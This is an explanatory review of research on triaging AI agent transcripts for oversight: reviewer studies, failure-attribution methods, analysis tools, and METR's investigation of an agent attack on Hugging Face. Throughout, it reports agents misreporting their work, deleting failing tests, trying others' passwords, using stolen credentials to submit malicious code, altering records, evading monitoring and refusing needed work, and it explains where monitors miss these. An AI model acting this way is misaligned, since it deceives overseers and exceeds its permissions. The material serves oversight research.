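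The reviewer may also be unable to recognise the error because the evidence against it is elsewhere in the transcript. In 72% of the 95 runs, the transcript contained evidence against the mistaken belief or action before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the evidence. Most often, an agent had it in its input and never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. One agent meant to check distances noted that they were "simulated", but still reported the gyms as verified.

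This is a good reason to show reviewers pairs of steps. In the film example, the comparison at step 16 looks fine until the reviewer sees the table from step 12. TrajDebug's requirement to quote both sides of a contradiction would help human readers, who could check the quotations without searching the whole transcript. An agent's own warnings are a less reliable guide. A problem was flagged in only 31% of the runs, and no response fully removed the error. Often the agent made a new plan but kept the false belief behind the old one.

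A single step may not explain the failure. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault in 34 of the 95 runs. If each fault was enough to cause the failure on its own, correcting only one would not have rescued the run. Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less suited to failures caused by several interacting errors.

The benchmark has a more basic problem. According to the original logs, in 26 of the 58 long Who&When runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the agent in charge, and the run crashed. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the one in charge for 21 of those 25 failures. The agents they blamed may well have made mistakes, but correcting those mistakes might not have prevented the crash. Accuracy on the long runs therefore partly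 measures agreement with labels that don't record what ended the run.

The crash count is reliable because it comes from a simple text search, but the findings about where faults entered are less certain. Claude made those judgements, with high confidence in only 38 of 95 records, and Wang and colleagues have not yet compared a sample with human annotations made under the same rules. The runs were also not a random sample. In the 486 customer-service and coding failures that Qi and colleagues collected, by contrast, the decisive errors tended to come in the middle or later, because the agents spent the early steps gathering information. A rule such as "read the first fifth" would work poorly on those runs.

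When Claude read the full transcripts carefully, with a slightly different target, its answers matched the human labels 45% of the time, which is about as accurate as the best methods. Some of the answers scored as wrong in these tests may therefore be reasonable places to start reading. To find out how many, people would have to judge the answers themselves as well as compare them with the labels.

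### When nobody knows that the run failed

All these methods start from a run already known to have failed. FALAT even uses the wrong final answer to form its expectation. Benchmarks come with an answer key that shows which runs failed, but someone overseeing agents at work often has none. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that an agent can fail silently, so diagnosis has to start by asking whether it failed.

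Finding where a failed run went wrong is hard for current models. Oh and colleagues tested how well various scores separate successful from failed customer-service runs. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Their own score ranged from 0.66 to 0.87, depending on the agent and the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, ranged from 0.52 to 0.90.

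Errors at this stage add to errors in attribution. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs failed, and a detector flags 80 of them along with 180 (20%) of the 900 successes. That is roughly as good as the best results in Oh and colleagues' test. If an attribution method then names the right step in half of the flagged failures, the reviewer gets 260 steps to read, of which 40 are correct. The 180 successful runs have no decisive error step, but a method like SOAP always returns the step with the highest score.

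An agent can also complete its task and still misbehave along the way. If the sales report had passed its final check, nobody would have looked for a decisive error, and the password attempt would have gone unnoticed.

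## Do people find more errors when shown less?

Showing reviewers less of a transcript helps only if they notice what is wrong. In experiments with condensed views of agents' work, people have usually finished sooner and felt more confident in their judgements, but they haven't clearly caught more errors.

The most direct evidence comes from three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser. Its ordinary display lists every action with an explanation, summarises each group of actions and keeps screenshots.

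### Small errors in a long list

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could watch it, correct it or take over. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. Most often, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. This happened to six participants. Only three of them noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer.

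Another participant added two side dishes to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, but the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the log. Even a complete transcript includes the agent's claims about its work, which can be wrong, so a reader has to check them against what the tools or web pages returned.

Participants found the display wordy and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer. The study had no second display for comparison, so it shows that people miss errors when given the full list, but not that the list's length causes them to miss errors.

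### Three shorter views

In the second study, participants looked at finished runs and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three condensed views by hand and kept the full log available beside them.

| View | What it contains | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
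| Citation | A short justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | Requirements for a correct answer, and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

The ranking of the views is suggestive at best. Each percentage in the first column comes from about 23 judgements, so the flowchart and the specification differ by only six answers. Each view also had its own set of tasks, including only two with wrong answers, and the flowchart's tasks may have been harder.

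In half of their explanations, participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can follow a logical plan and carry out one step badly. In the first study, participants asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and the agent often failed because it didn't scroll down to the section that listed them. A flowchart box labelled "check the appetizer page" would look the same whether or not the agent had scrolled.

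Reading only pivotal steps carries a similar risk. In the mathematics traces that Bogdan and colleagues resampled, planning sentences were among the most influential, so a list of pivotal steps could resemble the flowchart. Turn 11 of the sales report looks sound to a reviewer who hasn't read turn 4. It is therefore safer to use a pivotal step as a place to start reading than as a substitute for the steps it depended on and the steps that carried it out. None of the three views selected steps by their measured effect, so the comparison is indirect.

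Leaving out the process also has drawbacks. Participants using the specification went back to the full log eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart, and some found the checklist hard to connect to what the agent had done. But participants liked the list of assumptions because it revealed choices that nobody had asked the agent to make.

### Faster and more confident, with as many errors missed

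For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full log and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four runs with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

The results use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare effects measured in different units. For two separate groups of judgements,

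g = (new average − ordinary average) / SD × (1 − 3 / (4m − 1))

where SD is the pooled standard deviation and m is the total number of judgements minus two. The last factor corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one, with a standard deviation of about 62. The difference is −41/62, or −0.67, and the correction brings it to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

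| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Participants were slightly more accurate with the new display only because they twice rejected a correct answer with the ordinary display and never did so with the new one. The published percentages and average ratings imply that they caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24.

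Twelve participants are enough to reveal a very large effect or a problem worth studying further, but not to settle whether a display helps. The interval for time includes zero, so the data are compatible with no saving, and also with a saving more than twice as large as the estimate. With 24 wrong answers per display, the true difference in the share of errors caught could plausibly be as much as 28 percentage points in either direction. The interval for the increase in confidence only just excludes zero, and it treats the judgements as independent even though one person could contribute more than one, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

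Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green check marks reassured people, which is a plausible reason for the extra confidence. The checklist followed the agent's own account, so it showed a check mark even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. Any triage tool that builds its summary from the agent's messages could have the same flaw, and one that uses a judge model would add the judge's mistakes.

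### Showing only the evidence

Another condensed view produced a similar pattern. For *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) first reviewed 96 web agent runs by hand and found that a reader needed only 25% of the steps to verify the answer. Their tool uses a language model to pick out the pages the agent relied on, then reopens them live with the agent's searches and filters in place and the relevant parts highlighted.

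Fourteen people reviewed four answers with the tool and another four with a more ordinary display that had source links. Both displays included the full list of steps. For the answers they got right, participants took 130 seconds with the tool and 168 without it. When the agent was wrong, they gave the right answer in 68% of cases with the tool and 61% without, a difference of two answers out of 28. Average confidence on a seven-point scale was 6.1 with the tool and 4.8 without. The differences in time and confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy wasn't.

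The 25% figure also depends on what the reviewer wants to know. Zhang and colleagues excluded failed attempts and abandoned searches because the final answer didn't depend on them. Under that rule, a reviewer of the sales report wouldn't see the agent try a colleague's password, because the attempt failed and didn't affect the result.

A better layout can improve accuracy when people already know what they are looking for. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) reorganised agents' records into timelines, activity feeds and file previews, without removing any category of information. Eight participants answered questions about what the agent had done, such as how it had spent its time. With the new layout, they took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the older display. One participant's score of 50% with the older display accounts for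 part of the accuracy gap. The questions came with guidance on where to look, so the study tested how well people find a known item. Noticing an unexpected error is harder, because nobody has told the reviewer what to look for.

### Checks that couldn't reveal the defect

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied what happens when people have to think of that question themselves. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the required checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, test it with their own examples and question the agent.

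In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily expose this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
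|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most participants checked the agent's work, but in 34 of the 43 unsuccessful cases they never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. This is the best argument for condensed views in any of these studies, because a tool that shows people such evidence might prevent many of the misses. When participants produced such evidence themselves, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases. But they had already thought of the right risk to test, and someone who sees the same evidence without that risk in mind might well overlook the defect.

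Participants' confidence was almost useless for identifying unsuccessful cases. In 79% of those cases, they gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for their confidence that the code met all the requirements. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.1 for defects they fixed and 3.5 for the others. A team that relies on human reviewers might therefore learn more by asking how thoroughly they checked than how sure they are. The thoroughness ratings were much more useful for comparing one person's work on different tasks than for comparing different people.

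Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat a faster review as a better one.

Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If the effect is real, people reviewing a long series of mostly sound runs could lose vigilance well before the next error.

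The defects were deliberate, the tasks were short, and success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate of 39% is weak evidence of how often people would catch defects in real projects.

### How developers review agents in practice

Developers already have ways to read less. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, most of whom used coding agents every day. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Instead, they wrote instructions beforehand, agreed on a plan with the agent, and reviewed the result afterwards.

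The interviews revealed four shortcuts in that final review. Some developers judged the work by the plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Many accepted code that passed its tests, or looked over summaries and selected parts of the code for anything odd. When the work involved unfamiliar technology, they tended to trust the agent. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit".

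How much people checked depended on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Developers also had to review the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else.

These shortcuts are reasonable when time is limited, but the experiments show how two of them can fail. Judging by the plan misses a badly executed step, and relying on tests would have missed the silent defects, which all passed. The interviews can't show how often the shortcuts let errors through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Now that agents often work alone for much longer, watching them may matter more and spot checks may work less well.

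### Can reviewers rely on an agent's plan and closing report?

Many reviews begin with the plan and closing report that the agent wrote. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared both with the log of tool calls in 5,851 real coding sessions. The program running the agent records that log, so the agent can't choose what to include.

The average report referred to only about one action in eleven. This is partly unavoidable, because the median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked a language model to reconstruct from each report which types of action the agent had taken, such as reading, editing or running commands. It scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Reports were almost as complete for sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code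 as for other sessions, so a reviewer can't use a report's completeness to tell which sessions need attention.

Agents skipped an average of 28% of the steps in their plans. The real figure may be higher because the comparison used only six broad types of action, so editing the wrong file would still count as a planned edit.

To see whether reports describe the plan or the work, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated

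repair = share of the report that fits the plan − share that fits the log

where a claim fits if its type of action appears in the same order. For example, suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but stops after the edit. If its report claims an edit and a test run, the whole report fits the plan but only half fits the log, so the repair score is 0.5.

The median score was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log (a rank correlation of .55). Some of this correlation may come from how the two were measured, because a log that lacks the plan's types of action will often lack the report's too, which raises both the measured departure and the report's score. If the rest of the correlation is real, the report is least useful to a reviewer in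 the sessions where the plan is also a poor guide.

Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code afterwards in sessions that departed from the plan than in other sessions (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). A triage rule that sends people to the runs that strayed furthest from the plan would therefore probably do little to find code that needs correcting.

Some of the claims had no basis in the log. According to one report, all tests passed, but the agent had only searched the test files, not run them. According to another, the agent had uploaded its changes, but it had only checked their status. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support for 36. Simple matching rules couldn't settle these claims, so the share supported among all claims is probably higher. A judge model rated 66 of the same 99 as supported, which suggests that asking a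 model to verify a report can give false reassurance.

Developers do catch some of these false reports. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of them, the agent had misreported its own work. That share grew over time even as the rate of such episodes fell. The count excludes false reports that the developer believed.

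Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose that review tools mark claims about results when the log contains no action that could have verified them. If an agent wrote "all tests pass" without running the tests, the reviewer would see the problem at once.

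## How do investigators triage transcripts in practice?

Investigators have to decide which transcripts to collect before they can choose which steps to read. The best-documented example is METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a specified software flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those joined the attack, mainly to learn how the benchmark scored their work. The three investigators wanted to know what the agents had done, why, and whether they had tried to hide it.

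### Finding the right transcripts

OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. The investigators could test this selection because they also had a copy of the agents' message board. They drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent look for the transcript each one came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, but the agent found the transcripts for only three of them.

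Three out of 15 gives only a rough estimate, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

For the investigators' last visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every agent that had used the message board, whether or not its transcript mentioned the break-in. It returned 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the analysis agent traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and found a likely author for another six.

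From the larger set, the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name, not a stage of one of the agents' joint projects as they had thought. A successor using the same name had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. The investigators could not have made up for the missing transcripts by choosing different steps within the first 285. Other reviewers could run the same check if they have a separate record of what agents did, such as a network log, and can trace a random sample of its entries to the transcripts they selected.

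### From 1,300 transcripts to a few snippets

The investigators had analysis agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these agents often managed sub-agents. They ran twelve sweeps over the whole collection, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. In each sweep, the model listed the most relevant entries in every stretch of transcript, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.

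Another analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, looked up some of the context, and wrote a report with the most notable examples. The investigators read reports and snippets, along with many messages from the board and some randomly chosen passages. Most of what they read had therefore been through two rounds of selection by a model. If each round kept 80% of the important passages, only 64% would reach a person.

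The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, more than three people could absorb in six days. The investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the final analysis for three of the twelve sweeps, and they read the analysis for a fourth sweep quickly. The reports were far shorter than the transcripts, but they still needed triage.

OpenAI provided free API credits for using its models, and METR estimates that the work used about $400,000 worth, or about $300 per transcript, including repeated sweeps and other analysis. OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At the higher limit, a model could process 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each in just over three minutes, compared with the 34 years a person would need. Few outside reviewers could work on this scale without similar help from the developer.

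The investigators came closest to looking for pivotal steps when they rated messages by their effect on the agents that read them. A model scored each reading of a message from 1 to 5 by how much the agent then changed what it was doing. The investigators squared these scores before adding them up and found that importance was highly concentrated. Squaring accounts for some of this concentration. If all five scores were equally common, the fives would make up 33% of the total before squaring and 45% after.

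These scores are a model's interpretation of what happened. An agent that read about the attack and then joined it might have joined anyway. The investigators couldn't check this by resampling the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access even for its own researchers. To keep resampling possible after an incident, a company would have to preserve access to the model as well as its transcripts.

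### What the analysis agents got wrong

One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another invented several differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second review helps less when both reviewers share this bias. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

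False alarms were fairly easy to correct. A sweep for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten examples, and only three to six were real. Missed cases are harder to notice, because nobody reads what a sweep leaves out. An early sweep for deception did not detect that agents had altered some of the records, and a later sweep designed to find these alterations still missed several.

The investigators couldn't rule out that the analysis agents were lying. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators found no specific lies but doubted they would have noticed them. Repeating some of the analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful check, though two models can make the same mistake.

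METR believes that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have completed a similar investigation in six days without AI. The examples don't give an error rate, which would require transcripts with known answers.

### Transect: one timeline for a long run

Transect, the tool that Pilditch and colleagues built at the UK AI Security Institute, helps a reviewer understand a single run that may include dozens of agents. It numbers the agents' outputs in order and places everything else on the resulting timeline. The numbers don't show how much time passed between outputs.

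Programs called scanners then add information to the timeline. Structural scanners extract recorded events without using a language model. These events can include a message from a human operator, the launch of a sub-agent, or a compaction, in which the harness condenses an agent's earlier text to free up space. Structural scanners can only extract what the harness recorded, so an event missing from the log may still have happened.

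Judged scanners use a language model. The main one divides the run into phases and gives each a label, such as "benchmark construction" or "manuscript write-up", from a list the analyst wrote beforehand. The list also includes "none of the above", so the model doesn't have to choose a label that doesn't fit. A reviewer can open any phase and read excerpts from its turns, or follow a link to the full transcript.

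By default, the judge sees only up to 300 characters of each turn's message and 300 of its reasoning, plus the names of the tools used and any instructions to sub-agents. The message and reasoning excerpts total about 100 words, or about a twentieth of the lead agent's average turn in the run that Pilditch and colleagues examined. They could easily leave out a brief attempt to use somebody's password.

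Transect also defaults to examining the earliest successful attempt at a task, or the earliest attempt if none succeeded, so analysts investigating failures may need to choose an attempt themselves.

### What the lead agent's turns leave out

In that run, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper about detecting when changes in data make a model less accurate. A human operator could help with practical problems over a chat service. The lead agent made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents, which generated 89% of the run's 13 million tokens.

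For this analysis, the judge received the full text of each of the lead agent's 580 outputs, along with up to three outputs on each side. It labelled every output five times, and all five labels matched for about 82% of the outputs. Pilditch and colleagues stress that this agreement doesn't show the labels are right, which would require comparing them with independent human labels.

A person would need roughly 75 hours to read just the lead agent's share, about 1.4 million tokens. They would learn how the agent planned the work, what it asked its sub-agents to do and what the sub-agents reported back, but would miss much of how the paper was made. Reviewing and writing the manuscript took about three-quarters of the tokens that Transect counts as new work, and sub-agents did almost all of it.

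The reader would also miss much of the contact between sub-agents. A custom scanner found 922 cases in which one session (a separately logged conversation or task) opened a file that another had written. In 346 of them, both sessions were sub-agents. For example, one sub-agent opened a critical review of the paper after being told to fix five major problems and four minor ones. A reviewer would have to check its later edits to see whether it fixed them.

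The paper's references are a more serious example, because Pilditch and colleagues couldn't confirm 18 of the 46 in public registries, compared with 4 of 69 in a human-written paper on the same problem. An unconfirmed reference isn't necessarily invented. Citation sub-agents used about 5 million tokens, so a reviewer tracing a doubtful reference would probably need their transcripts.

Transect only partly closes this gap. By default, it labels sub-agents by their instructions, not their actions, so a sub-agent that was asked to search the literature but spent its run fixing code would still have a literature label. An experimental setting also gives the judge excerpts of what the sub-agent did. The purpose of 558 of the 922 file accesses remained unclear.

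The lead agent's turns can still show where to look next. The judge labelled only two of its outputs "hypothesising", and both handed theoretical work to a sub-agent. It labelled 56 as reflection and 27 as interpreting evidence. The timeline therefore also shows how rare hypothesising was, which a reviewer who read only a few important steps would have trouble noticing. But the judge gave each output only one main label, so it may have missed hypotheses that came up during other work.

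Pilditch and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and don't claim to have measured what caused what. For instance, they found that a new phase began within three steps of 18 of the 57 operator messages, but this doesn't show that the messages redirected the agent. The run had 129 phases, and if the changes had been scattered at random, more than half of all points would have had one within the next three steps. The share may have been lower for operator messages because they were concentrated in the long opening stretch, when the agent was mostly setting up its tools.

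### Inspect Scout: one question, many transcripts

Transect is built on Inspect Scout, a library for running scanners over large collections of transcripts. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a workflow for using it. The analyst starts with a broad question, organises the transcripts and reads some of them. The analyst then narrows the question, builds a scanner, compares its results with human labels and uses the findings.

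Dubois and colleagues advise reading some transcripts in full and only the beginning and end of others. They suggest choosing runs that look odd, such as those that succeeded in suspiciously few steps or those in which a model solved a hard task after failing easier ones. Reading about five turns on either side of a moment of interest can be more useful than reading the whole run.

In their worked example, agents did unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity tasks. Some had refused to take a necessary step because they considered it too dangerous. A search for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few such cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. The analysts therefore had a judge model read each transcript in full and sort it into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. They decided against stopping at the first refusal, because an agent may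 refuse at first and then do the task.

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. In an earlier study of 6,390 cybersecurity runs, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* also describes scanners that detect when agents suspect they are being tested or try to use unavailable tools. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, has used similar tools to find cheating in its own evaluations and describes this work in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

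To check for missed cases, people in this workflow also read some of the transcripts that the scanner did not flag. When the behaviour is rare, a sample of 100 can still contain no missed cases even if the scanner missed many. Suppose a scanner flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts, all correctly, and people read 100 of the other 950 and find nothing. The true rate of missed cases among those 950 could still be about 3%, or about 28 transcripts. The scanner would then have caught only 50 of 78 cases, a recall of 64%.

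Dubois and colleagues also suggest asking a model to find the "critical juncture", where an agent departed from a known solution. This is closer to a decisive error than to a pivotal step, because the model finds it by comparing the run with a correct solution.

### Docent: patterns across runs

Transluce, an AI research organisation, built Docent to find broken tasks and surprising behaviour in agent transcripts. In one early example, Docent showed that agents were trying to use software packages missing from their test environment. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate on InterCode, a coding benchmark, from 68.6% to 78%. The rerun tested the diagnosis by changing the environment rather than a step in a transcript.

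The first version of Docent relied on searching for a behaviour and grouping the results. In Transluce's *Search and clustering*, the organisation now advises against using this as the main workflow. The replacement is an analysis plan, a short program that a coding agent writes and a person can inspect. To find out why a model fails, for example, the plan might work as follows:

1. A database query selects the failed runs.
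2. A language model reads each run and summarises its main mistake.
3. Another query collects the summaries.
4. A language model groups them into types of failure.

The person receives a list of common failures with links to runs. Transluce's *Docent Agent* explains that each step can cite only material it received directly. In the example above, the last step received only summaries, so it can't cite the original transcripts. To check its grouping, a reader has to go back through the summaries.

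Transluce's *Analysis Plans* warns that a language model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even if there isn't one. METR's investigators encountered the same kind of error. *Analysis Plans* recommends having the model measure each transcript separately, for example by how long the agent spent exploring files, and leaving the comparison to a person.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used judge models this way on 8,600 real coding sessions. One judge looked for agents that overstated their success, and another for agents that weakened monitoring or review without permission. In one case, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although its reasoning showed that it had deleted one that was failing.

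In the public part of the data, the judges found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions (about 86 of nearly 5,000) and severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% (about 95). That is few enough for people to read, so this is a practical way to choose sessions for review. But Zhang designed the judges mainly to avoid false alarms in severe cases, which usually means missing more real ones. Among sessions from Transluce's own work, the rates were only 0.1% and zero, so the share of sessions flagged also depends heavily on whose agents are examined.

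### What each method brings to the reader's attention

Automated Information Triage, which a keynote speaker proposed at ICML in 2026, begins with experts defining what the evaluation is supposed to show, what counts as success and which milestones matter. Scanners and judge models then examine the transcripts and the files the agent produced. The reviewer receives key decision points, an account of the run and links to the evidence. Asking experts first should help the models recognise specialised mistakes, but may also steer them towards problems the experts already expect. The speaker left open how valid the resulting signals are and how well the method transfers to other tasks.

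| Method | What the reader sees first | What determines the selection |
|---|---|---|
| METR's investigation | Reports and snippets about twelve behaviours | Model ratings, with some random samples |
| Transect | A timeline of one run | The reader chooses from labelled phases and recorded events |
| Inspect Scout | Transcripts or messages that match a question | A scanner that people check against their own labels |
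| Docent | Patterns across many runs | Database queries and a model's reading of each run |
| Automated Information Triage | Key decision points and supporting evidence | Scanners and judge models guided by experts |

None of these methods measures a step's causal influence. Transluce's sample instructions for Docent prompt a model to explain why certain failures were "decisive", but the explanation is only the model's assessment. The keynote's "key decision points" likewise come from scanners and judge models, not from rerunning the agent.

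In the sales report run, the methods could lead a reviewer to different turns. A scanner for attempts to use other people's accounts should find the password at turns 18 and 19. A model looking for a critical juncture might choose turn 4, if it had a correct solution to compare against. The rewrite at turn 11 would probably appear as a new phase on Transect's timeline, but someone would still have to restart the agent from turn 11 to learn how much the rewrite lowered the chance of success.

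## What does a review of pivotal steps miss?

Even with a perfect list of a run's pivotal steps, a reviewer who read each one carefully would still miss some problems, because a step is pivotal only if it changes what comes after it. Many steps may each have a small influence, or an action may do damage without affecting the rest of the run. The cause may also lie outside the visible reasoning, and sometimes the problem is a step the agent never took.

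### Many small pushes

Macar and colleagues used misleading hints to study spread-out influence. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with and without a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. After the model had attempted each version 100 times, they kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

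They then removed the hint from the question and had the model continue from the first sentence of that reasoning, then the first two, and so on to the end, sampling 100 answers at each length. With the hint gone, any remaining bias towards the hinted wrong answer had to come from the reasoning text. The share of hinted answers rose as the text got longer, usually gradually, without a jump at any one sentence.

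The individual sentences were plausible enough that the model didn't immediately backtrack. The hint also seems to have made the model less likely to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and warn that a monitor looking for deception may find no sentence that is a lie. Their experiment shows how a hidden influence can operate, but it doesn't measure how often this happens, because they chose questions on which the hint worked. In earlier work they cite, such hints usually failed to change the answer.

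Resampling has trouble with a run like this even when the total effect is large. Take 20 steps that each raise the chance of a bad outcome by 2 percentage points, from 30% to 70% in all. With 100 rollouts at each point, the standard error of a difference is about 7 points, so each push is less than a third of the typical chance error. To detect a 2-point change four times out of five, a researcher would need about

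392 × (10/2)² = 9,800 rollouts at each point,

because 392 are enough for a 10-point change and the number grows with the square of the precision. Meanwhile, chance alone would make the top-ranked sentence in a 144-sentence trace appear to move the outcome by nearly 20 points. A reviewer who followed the ranking would read that sentence, which probably isn't one of the 20.

The simplest remedy is to compare points far apart in the transcript. A hundred rollouts from before the first push and another hundred from after the last would clearly show the 40-point change, but not which steps produced it, so the reviewer would still have to read everything in between.

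A reviewer with many similar runs can do better by comparing them. Macar and colleagues pooled similar sentences across many traces in their résumé experiment. They estimated that differences in which kinds of sentence appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the effect of a candidate's apparent ethnicity and gender on the interview decision. The estimate comes from a regression rather than from resampling, and the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. A company that uses an agent for the same task every day could look for bias this way, but a company reviewing a one-off run would have no similar runs to compare it with.

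### Harm that changes nothing afterwards

The password attempt in the sales report run had no effect on the later code or the result, so resampling would rank it near the bottom. The extreme case is an agent's last action, which has no later steps to influence. If the agent had finished by emailing the report to a competitor, the rows would still have been in the same order.

Little is known about how the scores would turn out in real cases. In the run where an agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and then waited 81 turns for a reply, Wang and colleagues counted 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only the renaming and the message to the wrong colleague changed anything outside the agent. The task didn't authorize the agent to edit user accounts, and the agent never changed the name back.

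Nobody appears to have resampled this run, but the renaming's score would depend partly on how often the agent fails the task anyway. The run comes from *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark set in a simulated software company, where the best agent completed only 30% of the tasks. If this agent would have failed nearly every time, no step could have changed its chance of success by much, and the renaming would score close to zero.

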